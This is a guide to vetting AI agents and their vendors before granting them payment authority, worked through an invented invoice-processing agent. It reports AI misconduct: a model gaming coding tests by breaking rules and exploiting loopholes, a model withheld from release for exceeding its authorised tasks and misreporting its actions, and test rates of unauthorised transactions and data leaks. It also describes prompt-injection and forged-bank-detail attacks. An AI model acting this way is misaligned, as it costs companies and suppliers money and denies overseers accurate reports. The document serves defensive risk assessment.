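# Evidence About AI Vendors and Integrations: What to Require Before Granting Consequential Authority

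## The decision and the system it concerns

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools rather than only answering questions. Agents file expense claims, draft credit assessments, close support tickets, change server settings and pay bills. Many organisations buy their agents from an outside vendor, which has often built the product around someone else's model (the trained system that produces the text or the decisions). The AI Agent Index (2025), compiled by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities, documented 30 prominent agents and found that most of them run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models of three American companies.

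Somebody in the buying organisation then has to decide what the product may do without a person approving each step. Authority here covers both what the organisation permits and what the system is technically able to do. These can differ, as when a written policy forbids an agent to release payments but its login allows it to. In that case, the login's permissions are the better guide to the risk.

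The person deciding usually cannot inspect the system's internals, so they have to rely on the vendor's documents, reports by outside auditors, checks on each integration (a connection that lets the system read from or act on another system), and tests in the organisation's own setting. This evidence should provide assurance, meaning justified confidence in a stated claim. The claim must be specific enough that a tester can check it and may find it false, such as "This agent, with these permissions, will not change a supplier's bank details in response to an emailed request", rather than "This vendor is reliable". How much evidence the organisation needs depends on the consequence, meaning the harm that could follow if the agent uses its authority wrongly, including whether anyone can undo the harm and who bears it. The organisation should record its decision in an authorisation record, a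 written statement of what the system may do, on what evidence, under which controls and until when.

### The invoice agent

The example throughout is an invented company that receives 4,000 supplier invoices a month, averaging $3,000 each, and so pays suppliers about $12 million a month. A small vendor offers an agent to handle this work. The agent sends requests to a model that a large AI laboratory hosts on its own computers and that the vendor did not train. It connects to the company's email, where the invoices arrive; its accounting system, which holds the supplier records; and its bank.

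The agent could read invoices and extract the supplier, amount and due date; propose payments for an employee to approve; change the bank details on file for a supplier; and release money. Changing bank details is riskier than it looks, because whoever controls the account number on file receives every later payment to that supplier until someone notices. Suppliers do sometimes change banks, and fraudsters send emails that imitate their notices of a change.

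### The parts of a deployment

A buyer who treats "the AI" as one thing will assess the wrong object. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, divides an agent into four parts: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools it can use, and the environment in which it runs. In the post's example, an agent files receipts from a business trip. Its harness might include an instruction never to submit a claim without the user's confirmation. Without a connection to the expense software, the agent could read a receipt but do nothing further with it. Anthropic adds that a well-trained model can still be exploited through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool.

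For a buyer, this list needs two additions, credentials and an owner. Both appear in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, where Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) argue that an assessor should examine the deployed system, because a vendor, a product or a model release is too broad. (Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks.) Their minimum description of a deployment includes the model and its version, the harness and its policy settings, the catalogue of tools, the credentials and roles, the operating environment, the accountable owner, and the time at which this configuration was in force. If the agent can talk to other agents, the description must also cover what those agents may do on its behalf. For the invoice agent, the list is roughly as follows.

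| Part | In the invoice case | Who decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The laboratory's hosted model, in a particular version | The laboratory, and the vendor in choosing it |
| Product | The vendor's instructions, rules and software around the model | The vendor, with some settings left to the company |
| Connectors | The pieces of software that link the agent to email, accounting and the bank | Whoever wrote each one; the company chooses which to switch on |
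| Credentials | The logins and keys the agent uses in those three systems | The company |
| Setting | 4,000 invoices a month, the supplier list, the staff and their approval rules | The company |
| Owner | A named person who answers for the agent | The company |

The company has little say over the upper half of the table, but it controls the lower half, which largely determines how much harm a mistake would do. According to Hsu and colleagues, a vendor's documentation can establish what a product is capable of, but the buyer's own configuration establishes what the deployed copy can reach and do.

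### One product, two decisions

Suppose the company first gives the agent a login that can read the mailbox and accounting records but cannot write to either. This keeps the possible harm fairly contained. If the agent misreads an invoice, a wrong figure appears in a summary, and an employee may catch it. An outsider could still do some damage through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent follows them. Instructions hidden in an email might make the agent distort the summary or, if it has any way of sending messages, send supplier data outside the company.

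Now the company gives the agent bank credentials and write access to the supplier records. The vendor, model version and product are the same, and the agent misreads invoices as often as before. But when it misreads an invoice, it now sends out the wrong sum, and the hostile email can redirect a supplier's payments. Hsu and colleagues similarly call an agent with read-only credentials in a test environment "a different risk object" from the same product with production credentials.

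Evidence from the first arrangement applies only partly to the second. The company would learn a good deal from three months of read-only use about how accurately the agent extracts amounts. It would learn almost nothing about whether the agent resists a forged request to change an account number, because the agent had no means of changing one. Approval for reading therefore does not cover paying, which needs a separate decision with its own evidence.

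*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, similarly treats an agent's privileges as directly determining how much risk it can introduce. In one hypothetical scenario, close to the invoice case, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's privileges, including the ability to approve payments. The activity logs look normal because a trusted identity carried out each step, and an assessor who looked only at the model would find nothing wrong. Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few rights gets a system with many rights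 to act for them.

The same agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that advice rules out letting the invoice agent release money at all. But the guidance also recommends human approval for high-stakes actions and a gradual widening of access as experience accumulates, which suggests that the agencies expect some organisations to go further. The advice is best read as a default, so a company that wants to go beyond low-risk tasks has to justify doing so, and it would not be enough to show that the vendor's other customers do the same.

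Deciding on each deployment separately becomes impractical when there are too many of them. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its internal platform, and no committee could examine each agent separately. Hsu and colleagues propose assessing the platform itself, with a ceiling, enforced in software, on what any agent built there can do. Each agent then inherits the ceiling and needs its own assessment only for what is particular to it. However, a single breach of the ceiling invalidates the assessment of every agent that relies on it, and the ceiling is no evidence that a given agent does its job well. The invoice company's task is easier because it has one product and four possible actions, and deciding on each action separately costs little compared with the sums involved.

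### What the buyer and the vendor each cannot see

The buyer knows less about the product than the vendor does. It generally cannot inspect the training data, and it may not see how the product's internal rules work or learn when they change. Cleary Gottlieb's *Managing AI Risk* (2026), a law firm's advice to company boards, lists limited audit rights and restricted access to system logs among the usual obstacles, and warns that vendors often build other companies' AI into their services without the customer's knowledge. The AI Agent Index, which used only public sources available at the end of 2025, found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of its 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. A customer with some bargaining power may obtain more in confidence, though a small vendor may have little to provide.

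The small vendor itself rents the model from the laboratory and knows little more about it than the laboratory chooses to share. If the invoice company asks how the model behaves when an email contains planted instructions, the vendor may only be able to pass on the laboratory's published figures, which come from tests on other tasks with other tools.

The vendor also lacks information about the company, a problem that discussions of vendor transparency tend to overlook. The vendor does not know whether the company gave the agent a login with narrow permissions or an administrator's login. It does not know the company's suppliers or their invoice formats, or that two of them still send handwritten bills. It cannot tell whether an employee phones a supplier before accepting new bank details, or whether staff have stopped reading the proposals they approve. Anthropic says that its layered defences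 against prompt injection are no guarantee, and urges customers to think carefully about the tools, data, permissions and environments they give an agent. The customer makes those choices but may not have a clear view of them either. Hsu and colleagues note that even the teams that deploy agents do not always measure the agents' full reach.

Even if the vendor answered every question honestly and completely, the company would therefore still lack half the information it needs. A questionnaire can establish how the product works, but someone has to review the company's permissions to find out what the product can reach inside the company, and run it on the company's invoices to find out how it performs on them.

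### Who answers for harm

The European Union's AI Act splits duties between providers and deployers, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as the developers of AI systems and their users. In the invoice case, the vendor is the provider of the agent, the company is the deployer, and the laboratory is the provider of the underlying model. Among the AI systems the Act permits, those it classes as high-risk face the strictest rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product-safety law. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of stand-alone uses. Paying suppliers' invoices is not one of them, so the company should not expect the high-risk rules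 to replace its own checks, either now or in 2027.

Providers and deployers must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with these systems, though the amended Act does not require them to guarantee a particular level. The Act's transparency obligations have applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt. These obligations could matter if the agent writes to suppliers itself.

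Under one amended provision, a company that turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one takes over the role of provider, and the original provider must help it comply. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that help consists of adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. The invoice company has no such statutory claim on its vendor, but it can ask for the same three things and write them into the contract.

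In private law, liability usually depends first on contract. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that issues statements on how English law treats new technology, published its view of liability for AI harms in July 2026. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) summarises the Taskforce's reasoning. An AI system has no legal personality and so cannot be liable, which means responsibility falls on the people and companies that develop, deploy or use it. Where no contract settles the matter, the law of negligence usually will, and the Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Liability depends heavily on how much autonomy the system had and how closely anyone supervised it, or should have. Courts may disagree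 with the statement, and Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes that there is little case law. The party at the top of the supply chain can also protect itself in advance. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the example of a model developer that excludes liability for a customer's particular deployment and leaves the testing to the customer.

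The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could travel first and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. Another page of the website ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund. It argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the website, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the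 chatbot accurate. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

People often read too much into the ruling. It comes from a small-claims tribunal and concerned a false statement, whereas the invoice agent would take actions. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision does not address how a company and its vendor should divide a loss. The airline also did not produce the contract terms it tried to rely on, which leaves open whether better terms would have protected it. The case does support the narrower conclusion that a company that puts an AI system in front of the public is responsible for what the system says and has to show reasonable care. American regulators have reasoned similarly. Cleary Gottlieb cites an action in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite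 Aid had inadequately overseen, tested and monitored an AI system supplied by a third party.

The most likely victim is the invoice company itself. If the agent sends $3,000 to a fraudster's account, the company will generally still owe the real supplier and would have to recover the first payment from the fraudster, the bank or the vendor. Its claim against the vendor depends on what the two agreed beforehand and on whether anyone can reconstruct what happened. The cyber agencies warn that this is difficult when several components each contributed a step and keep separate logs. Recovery also depends on whether the vendor can pay. With $12 million passing through the agent every month, a small vendor might be unable to cover a serious loss even if its contract required it to.

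## Grading the authority by the harm it could do

"Handling invoices" covers actions with very different consequences, such as reading an invoice and paying it. A company that approves the whole job at once will require too much evidence for reading or too little for paying. It should grade each action by the harm it could do and require evidence to match.

The list of actions should come from the agent's credentials, which may allow more than the four intended actions of reading invoices, proposing payments, changing suppliers' bank details and releasing money. For example, if the agent's mailbox login also lets it send and delete email, a misled agent could write to suppliers in the company's name or delete a supplier's complaint. The company should either remove such extra permissions or grade them too. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for organisations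 adopting agents, also treats the power to represent the organisation or commit it to something as part of an agent's authority.

### What makes an action harmful

The grade depends first on the largest loss the agent could plausibly cause before someone stops it. That may be far more than the average invoice of $3,000, because an agent that can pay anything in the queue has access to about $12 million a month.

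The second criterion is whether the company can undo an action's effect, not just the database entry. A genuine supplier who is overpaid will usually return the money or credit it against the next invoice, but a fraudster will not.

Detection only helps if it comes in time. A monthly reconciliation of the accounts may find every wrong payment too late to recover any of them. An agent's speed makes this worse, because it could release a whole day's batch in minutes. With 4,000 invoices spread over about 21 working days, that batch is roughly 190 payments worth $570,000.

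It also matters who bears the harm and whether they had any say. A small supplier whose payment is misdirected may struggle to pay its own staff. In other settings, such as insurance claims, most of the harm may fall on members of the public who do not know an AI system was involved.

The last criterion is whether one fault repeats across many cases. A clerk's typing errors are mostly scattered, but an agent that reads "1.250,00" as 125,000 may do so on every invoice in that format. The World Economic Forum warns that one flaw in a shared model can spread across all of an organisation's agents at once. Hsu and colleagues describe a similar problem with shared platforms, where an overly broad credential template gives every agent built from it the same excessive access, and reviewing the agents one by one would miss the common cause.

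The grade should include the chance that a mistake, once made, leads to harm, which depends on the action and the checks around it. It should leave out how often the agent makes mistakes, because nobody knows this at the start and the purpose of the evidence is to find out. If buyers included it, an impressive demonstration could lower the grade and so reduce the evidence they asked for.

### Writing down what the agent may do

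Hsu and colleagues propose a standard form for stating an agent's authority, which they call a bounded claim. It states that the system functions reliably at a given level of autonomy, in a given domain of use, for given kinds of action and under given controls. They write the scope of a deployment D as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

The letters stand, in order, for the autonomy tier, the domain (including the data, customers and jurisdiction), the permitted actions, the prohibited actions and the controls.

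Each part of the claim can turn out to be false. The part about autonomy is false if the approval logs show that staff accept everything by reflex, and the part about the domain is false if the agent continues with a case outside it. The part about actions is false if the agent's login permits more than the listed actions. The part about controls is false if a documented control is missing from the running system.

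There are five autonomy tiers, plus a status for deployments that nobody has specified well enough to place.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over if it cannot continue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the task | The person is already doing it | Drafting a summary for an analyst |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each started by a person | The person | Drafting one email to a client |
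| T2 | Carries out several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person | Filling in a loan application and pausing before each change to a system |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure or when a set trigger occurs | The person, after a handover | Closing minor trading alerts and passing on the rest |
| T4 | Acts within fixed limits without approval at the time | The system, by moving to a tested safe state | Approving or declining card payments |
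| U | Has unspecified limits or no specified fallback | Undefined | Any agent whose owner cannot say what it may do |

A higher tier is not always more dangerous. Safety at T3 depends on a person suddenly taking over after watching a mostly reliable system. Hsu and colleagues cite decades of research showing that people do this badly, and argue that a T4 agent with hard limits and a tested way of stopping may be safer.

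Their second scale has twelve classes of action, ordered roughly by how hard each is to undo. The last column applies them to the invoice agent.

| Class | How hard to undo | What it could mean for invoices |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Not applicable | Opening an emailed invoice |
| A2 Analyse or compute | Not applicable | Comparing an invoice with the order |
| A3 Draft for a person | Fully reversible | Drafting a query for an employee to send |
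| A4 Recommend or route | Fully reversible | Proposing a payment |
| A5 Write to internal records | Reversible | Adding a note to a supplier's record |
| A6 Submit or commit internally | Semi-reversible | Closing a disputed invoice |
| A7 Communicate externally | Hard to reverse | Emailing a supplier |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Partially reversible | Scheduling a payment that staff can still cancel |
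| A9 Move funds | Irreversible | Releasing a payment |
| A10 Make a regulatory filing | Irreversible, with legal effect | Submitting a tax return |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Irreversible and risk-amplifying | Raising its own payment limit |
| A12 Delegate or create agents | Amplifying | Giving its bank login to another agent |

Reading is at the bottom of this scale because Hsu and colleagues, as they state in a footnote, ignore data theft and leakage through security weaknesses. On the action scale alone, they rate a fully autonomous read-only agent as less risky than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. That seems right for an agent that reads public price lists, but less so for one that reads a finance mailbox containing account numbers, contract prices and perhaps salary details. Nobody can undo a disclosure, and a fraudster with genuine invoices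 and account numbers can produce much better forgeries. For this reason, Hsu and colleagues attach six modifiers to the tier, one of which is the sensitivity of the data the agent can access. The other five are reversibility, the effect on customers and markets, whether the set of tools is fixed in advance, who stands behind the whole system, and how many parties it affects.

A cautious first claim for the invoice agent might read: "The agent is reliable at T2 for reading typed invoices from existing suppliers, comparing them with orders and proposing payments. An employee approves each payment, and the agent holds no bank credentials." The list of prohibited actions would include changing supplier records, releasing money and writing to suppliers. The two suppliers who send handwritten bills would fall outside the domain, and the agent should pass their invoices to an employee.

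The scheme is a working draft from September 2026, and it is not yet clear how consistently different reviewers would classify the same agent. It is still useful as a checklist, because a company that cannot fill in one of the five parts has found something to settle before approval.

### Two older rules that tie evidence to consequence

Car engineers have long had to decide how much to trust software tools they did not build, such as compilers, which translate their code into instructions that a car's computer can run. Part 8 of ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, covers such tools. Engineers first ask whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related system or allow one to go unnoticed. If it could, they ask how likely they are to prevent or catch the error in some other way. A tool that cannot cause such an error,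 or whose errors they would almost certainly catch, needs no special evidence. Otherwise they must qualify it, for example by testing it or assessing how its maker developed it. The recommended methods depend on how likely an error is to go undetected and how dangerous a failure in the car would be.

Under this rule, the same compiler may need qualification in one project but not in another, because the surrounding checks differ. Likewise, the invoice company needs less evidence that the agent reads amounts correctly if its accounting system compares every invoice with an order and blocks any mismatch.

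ISO (2018) is the current edition. A twelve-week ballot on a draft of its successor opened on 14 October 2026. The draft's scope still includes confidence in the use of software tools (ISO, 2026).

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a comparable rule for AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) bases the risk of using a model on two ratings. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to a decision relative to other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious a wrong decision would be, based on the severity of the harm and the probability that it would follow. The agency adapted the idea from an engineering standard for physics-based simulations of medical devices.

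The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation for 24 hours. The model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the risk is high. In the second, a model inspects images of every vial of an injectable drug to check whether it contains the right volume. The consequence is high because a wrong volume could cause medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures a representative sample from each batch, so the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium. As risk increases, the FDA expects models to meet stricter performance standards and may request more detail.

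Sampling catches widespread faults much better than isolated ones, so the vial example needs care when a buyer applies it elsewhere. Suppose an employee checks 80 of the month's 4,000 invoices, chosen at random. If the agent misreads one invoice in ten, the sample has an over 99.9% chance of including at least one error. If the month includes a single forged invoice, the sample has a 2% chance of including it. Sampling would justify a lower grade for the frequent misreadings but hardly any reduction for the lone forgery.

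The FDA's rule is not binding, and the drug centre's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still describes the document as a draft. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the departures of the commissioner and the chief AI officer have left the pace of the agency's AI work uncertain. But the agency has kept the basic idea. In August 2026, its medical-device centre published a discussion paper on generative AI that again considers both what the software does and the consequence of a wrong output. According to Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, the scale for what the software does runs from providing non-directive information, through directing an action and taking one under a professional's supervision, to full autonomy. Lenz notes that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

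Neither rule deals with attackers. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, and the FDA's draft explicitly excludes cybersecurity. An attacker will look for the cases that a check misses, so a check that catches nearly all honest errors may catch very few frauds. Matching invoices to orders would reveal a misread amount but not a forged change of bank account, because the amount would be correct. The company should therefore grade detection separately for mistakes and for deception, and use the worse grade.

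### Grading the four actions

Applied to the invoice agent, the six criteria give the following results. They assume that the company has not yet added any special checks.

| | Read invoices | Propose payments | Release money | Change bank details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before someone notices | Little money, but possibly supplier data | About $3,000 for each bad proposal that staff approve | About $3,000 each, or $570,000 for a day's batch | Every payment to that supplier in the meantime |
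| Can the company undo it? | A wrong figure, yes; a leak, no | Yes, until an employee approves | Usually, if a genuine supplier has the money; rarely, if a fraudster does | The record, yes; the payments, rarely |
| Detection in time | Likely for a wrong figure, unlikely for a leak | Depends on what the approver sees and checks | Only if a check comes before release | Unlikely, because later payments look normal |
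| Speed | Minutes for a whole mailbox | As fast as staff approve | Minutes for a day's batch | Seconds, with effects lasting for weeks |
| Who is harmed | Suppliers | Mainly the company | The company and unpaid suppliers | The company and unpaid suppliers |
| Does one fault repeat? | Across invoices with the same layout | Across invoices with the same layout | Across invoices with the same layout | Across every supplier whose notice a fraudster can forge |
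| Grade | Low, or medium if the mailbox is sensitive | Medium | High | Very high |

The grades involve judgement, and another company might draw the lines elsewhere. But it should not average the rows, because an easily corrected supplier record does not make money already sent any easier to recover.

Changing bank details moves no money itself, but the grade reflects the later payments that a false account number would misdirect. A single wrong payment costs about $3,000. If a supplier sends ten invoices a month and the company takes two months to notice the false number, the loss is 10 × $3,000 × 2 = $60,000, or twenty times as much. Two months is plausible because the company's records show the invoices as paid, while the supplier sees only a late payer and may wait before complaining. If the same forged notice works for twenty such suppliers, the loss is $1.2 million.

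A false account number also misleads careful employees. Every later payment has the right supplier, the right amount and a genuine invoice, so an employee who checks all three will approve it and send the money to the fraudster.

The twelve classes do not capture well the harm that an edit to a supplier's record could do. Such an edit looks like A5, an internal write, which Hsu and colleagues treat as reversible and place well below moving funds. In one of their examples, a bank lets an agent that handles payment exceptions write internally but forbids it to move funds or contact anyone outside. On that wording alone, the agent might be able to change the account number to which the bank's staff then send money. Hsu and colleagues expect disputes over borderline actions. The company should grade an edit to bank details by the payments it could redirect, which puts it at least level with A9,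 and should name bank details explicitly in the prohibited list.

### A recommendation that staff always accept

Proposing a payment received a medium grade because an employee decides whether to make it. If the employee approves everything, the agent in effect releases the money. Hsu and colleagues would move such a deployment from T2 to T3 regardless of its settings. The FDA's draft supports the same conclusion, since an approver who adds no information of their own leaves the model's influence high. The August discussion paper also allows for cases in between. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the agency thinks giving information and giving direction may lie on a continuum, and that a system may become more directive during a conversation.

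An acceptance rate of 100% does not prove that staff have stopped paying attention. A diligent employee would also accept all 4,000 proposals if they were all correct. Telling the two situations apart requires other evidence, such as how long approvals take and whether staff notice planted errors.

A company can calculate in advance whether its staff will have time for real review. Reviewing 4,000 invoices a month at five minutes each takes about 333 hours, or roughly two full-time employees. At 30 seconds each, it takes about 33 hours. A company that bought the agent to save labour may well have planned for only 33 hours, and if so, it should not grade the action as though each invoice will get a five-minute review.

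What the approver sees matters as much as how much time they have. T2 requires the system to show the approver the specific resource an action will affect. If the approval screen shows the supplier's name and the amount but not the account number, even an attentive employee cannot check where the money will go. For that kind of error, the company should treat proposing a payment as releasing the money, and grade it high.

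### Harmless permissions that combine

Suppose the company forbids the agent to release money but lets it read email, update supplier records and propose payments. A fraudster posing as a supplier emails new bank details. The agent updates the record and, when the next genuine invoice arrives, proposes the correct amount. An employee approves the payment and the money goes to the fraudster, although the agent never had permission to move funds. When people do this work, accountants guard against such fraud by separating duties, so that the person who maintains supplier records cannot also arrange payments. A company that gives one agent both jobs removes that protection, often without noticing, because each permission seemed reasonable when someone requested it.

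Leaks can arise in the same way. An agent that can both read supplier records and send routine emails could send the supplier list to a stranger. Reading the records is fairly safe if the agent cannot send anything out, and sending the emails is fairly safe if it has no access to confidential information.

Checking every combination of permissions soon becomes impractical. Four permissions form 11 groups of two or more, and twelve form 4,083. Starting from a harm and working backwards is easier. For money to reach an account that the supplier does not own, someone must supply a false account number, something must write it into the record, and someone must release a payment. The company can then identify which of these steps the agent performs and whether anyone independently checks the others.

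The steps may also be spread over several agents. Hsu and colleagues give the example of one agent that retrieves data, a second that builds a transaction and a third that submits it, which together do something none could do alone. They recommend recording and testing the combined action. The World Economic Forum treats agents that work together as one system when deciding what to authorise. This is harder to apply when two products from different vendors merely share a database, because people may not think of them as working together. Suppose the company already uses another agent to keep supplier records up to date. A forged notice could lead that agent to record a false account number, and the invoice agent would then propose payments to that account, even if it can only read the records. Proposing payments would then need the same grade as changing bank details, unless someone independently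 confirms every new account number before the first payment to it.

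## What a vendor's own documents can show

The first evidence for any of the four actions will probably come from the vendor. Suppose the vendor sends the invoice company a slide claiming "99% extraction accuracy", a completed security questionnaire, the names of two satisfied customers, and the system card for the laboratory's model, a published report on how the laboratory tested the model and what it found. Even if all of this is true, the company could still misjudge what the agent is fit to do.

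In late 2025 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority examined how a selection of large banks, insurers and pension funds were using AI. In a letter to the industry the following April, APRA (2026) reported that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries. The boards did not look closely enough at risks such as unpredictable model behaviour and the effect on critical operations, and many still lacked the technical knowledge to challenge what they heard. The letter does not give the number of boards concerned, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is. But these institutions have risk departments and bargaining power that a company with 4,000 invoices a month probably lacks.

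### How to read a claim

For any claim, a buyer can ask who ran the test and when, what exactly they measured, which version and settings they used, and what result would have counted as failure.

| Question | Why the answer matters for "99% extraction accuracy" |
|---|---|
| What exactly did the tester measure? | The figure could refer to characters, fields or whole invoices |
| Which version? | The vendor may since have switched to a cheaper model |
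| Which settings? | Clean typed files are easier to read than photographs of paper |
| Who ran the test? | Staff who tuned the product on the same invoices would get a flattering score |
| When? | Suppliers' formats and fraudsters' methods change |
| What would have counted as failure? | The tester may have left out invoices the agent could not read |

The answer to the first question alone can greatly change the result. If the agent reads 99% of whole invoices correctly, it gets 40 of the month's 4,000 wrong. If it reads 99% of fields correctly, and each invoice has three (supplier, amount and due date), it makes 120 errors, which could affect from 40 to 120 invoices. If it reads 99% of characters correctly, and the three fields contain 30 characters in total, it would get only about 74% of invoices entirely right (0.99³⁰, assuming that errors fall at random), leaving more than 1,000 with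 an error.

The definition of failure matters just as much. Suppose the agent passes 400 difficult invoices to an employee and reads 99% of the other 3,600 correctly. The vendor can truthfully claim 99% accuracy, although the agent correctly handled only 89% of all 4,000 invoices. A buyer needs both figures to estimate how many errors to expect and how much work remains for staff.

An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much such a choice can change a result. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave the model more than 100 coding tasks to estimate how long a task it could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The model often broke the rules or exploited loopholes. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, its usual rule,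 and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement, but a vendor could have chosen to report only the largest.

A test is also more convincing if a bad result has consequences. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks or accurately report what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The episode is little evidence about OpenAI's other models, but it shows that the company's tests can stop a release. A buyer can ask any vendor when a test last delayed a release and what the vendor changed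 afterwards.

### System cards

The system card is likely to be the most detailed document in the folder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one test fairly close to the invoice case. OpenAI gave its models tasks in realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management software. Ambiguous instructions and complex permissions made mistakes easy, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI counted harmful outcomes with and without a "confirmation policy", instructions that tell the model when to stop and get the user's approval.

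| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks, without the policy | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks, with the policy | 8.8% | 4.5% |

This setting cut the older model's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. OpenAI's own users get the policy by default, but a vendor that writes its own instructions for the model may have left it out. The invoice company should therefore ask which model the product uses and whether the product has an equivalent policy.

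OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, whereas most invoices are routine, so these rates don't predict how often mistakes will happen in ordinary use. For example, a 4.3% rate does not mean that 4,000 invoices a month would lead to 172 unauthorised payments. Comparing the rows is more informative than any single figure.

Many of the card's other tests also used different settings from a finished product. OpenAI ran its tests of attempts to get around restrictions without its production safeguards, and its deception tests without a standard instruction that all its products include. OpenAI's products may therefore behave better than the results suggest, but another company's product may lack some of these protections. The vendor should be able to list which protections come with the hosted model and which it has to supply itself.

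A model's card can change after launch. OpenAI amended the card for GPT-6 Astra on three dates in its first month. It corrected health scores after finding a misconfigured test, updated some of its alignment tests, and added results for two sibling models and a section on "dots", a line of always-on agents. It also expanded its warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. OpenAI's launch-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor. The amended card makes the same claim but adds that the model's awareness of being tested limits what the results can show. A sales slide based on the launch-day text would omit that caveat. The buyer should keep a dated copy of the card and check it against the exact model name. This can take some effort because the list on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page includes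 addenda and monthly updates, and the report on GPT-6.1 Terra is an addendum to the Astra card.

Even a model's exact name may not identify which variant was tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of one model that differed only in their safeguards. With the outer filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout. For about two weeks, therefore, the name "GPT-6.2 Astra" applied both to variants that refused these requests and to one that rarely did.

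### Benchmark scores and demonstrations

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare models. Vendors often quote the gain over an earlier model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on an internal benchmark of long professional workflows. A gain from 40% to 46.2% would remove about a tenth of the errors, whereas a gain from 90% to 96.2% would remove more than half. A buyer would not learn from either gain what the remaining errors were. Because the benchmark is internal, the buyer also has to take the scoring on trust.

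A model's settings can affect its benchmark score more than an upgrade to a newer model does. Buntz reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line work, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 and its predecessor 88.0. Sol scored 91.9 in a mode that divides the work among several agents. A vendor that quotes the highest figure but runs the ordinary mode to save money is quoting a score for a different configuration from the one it sells.

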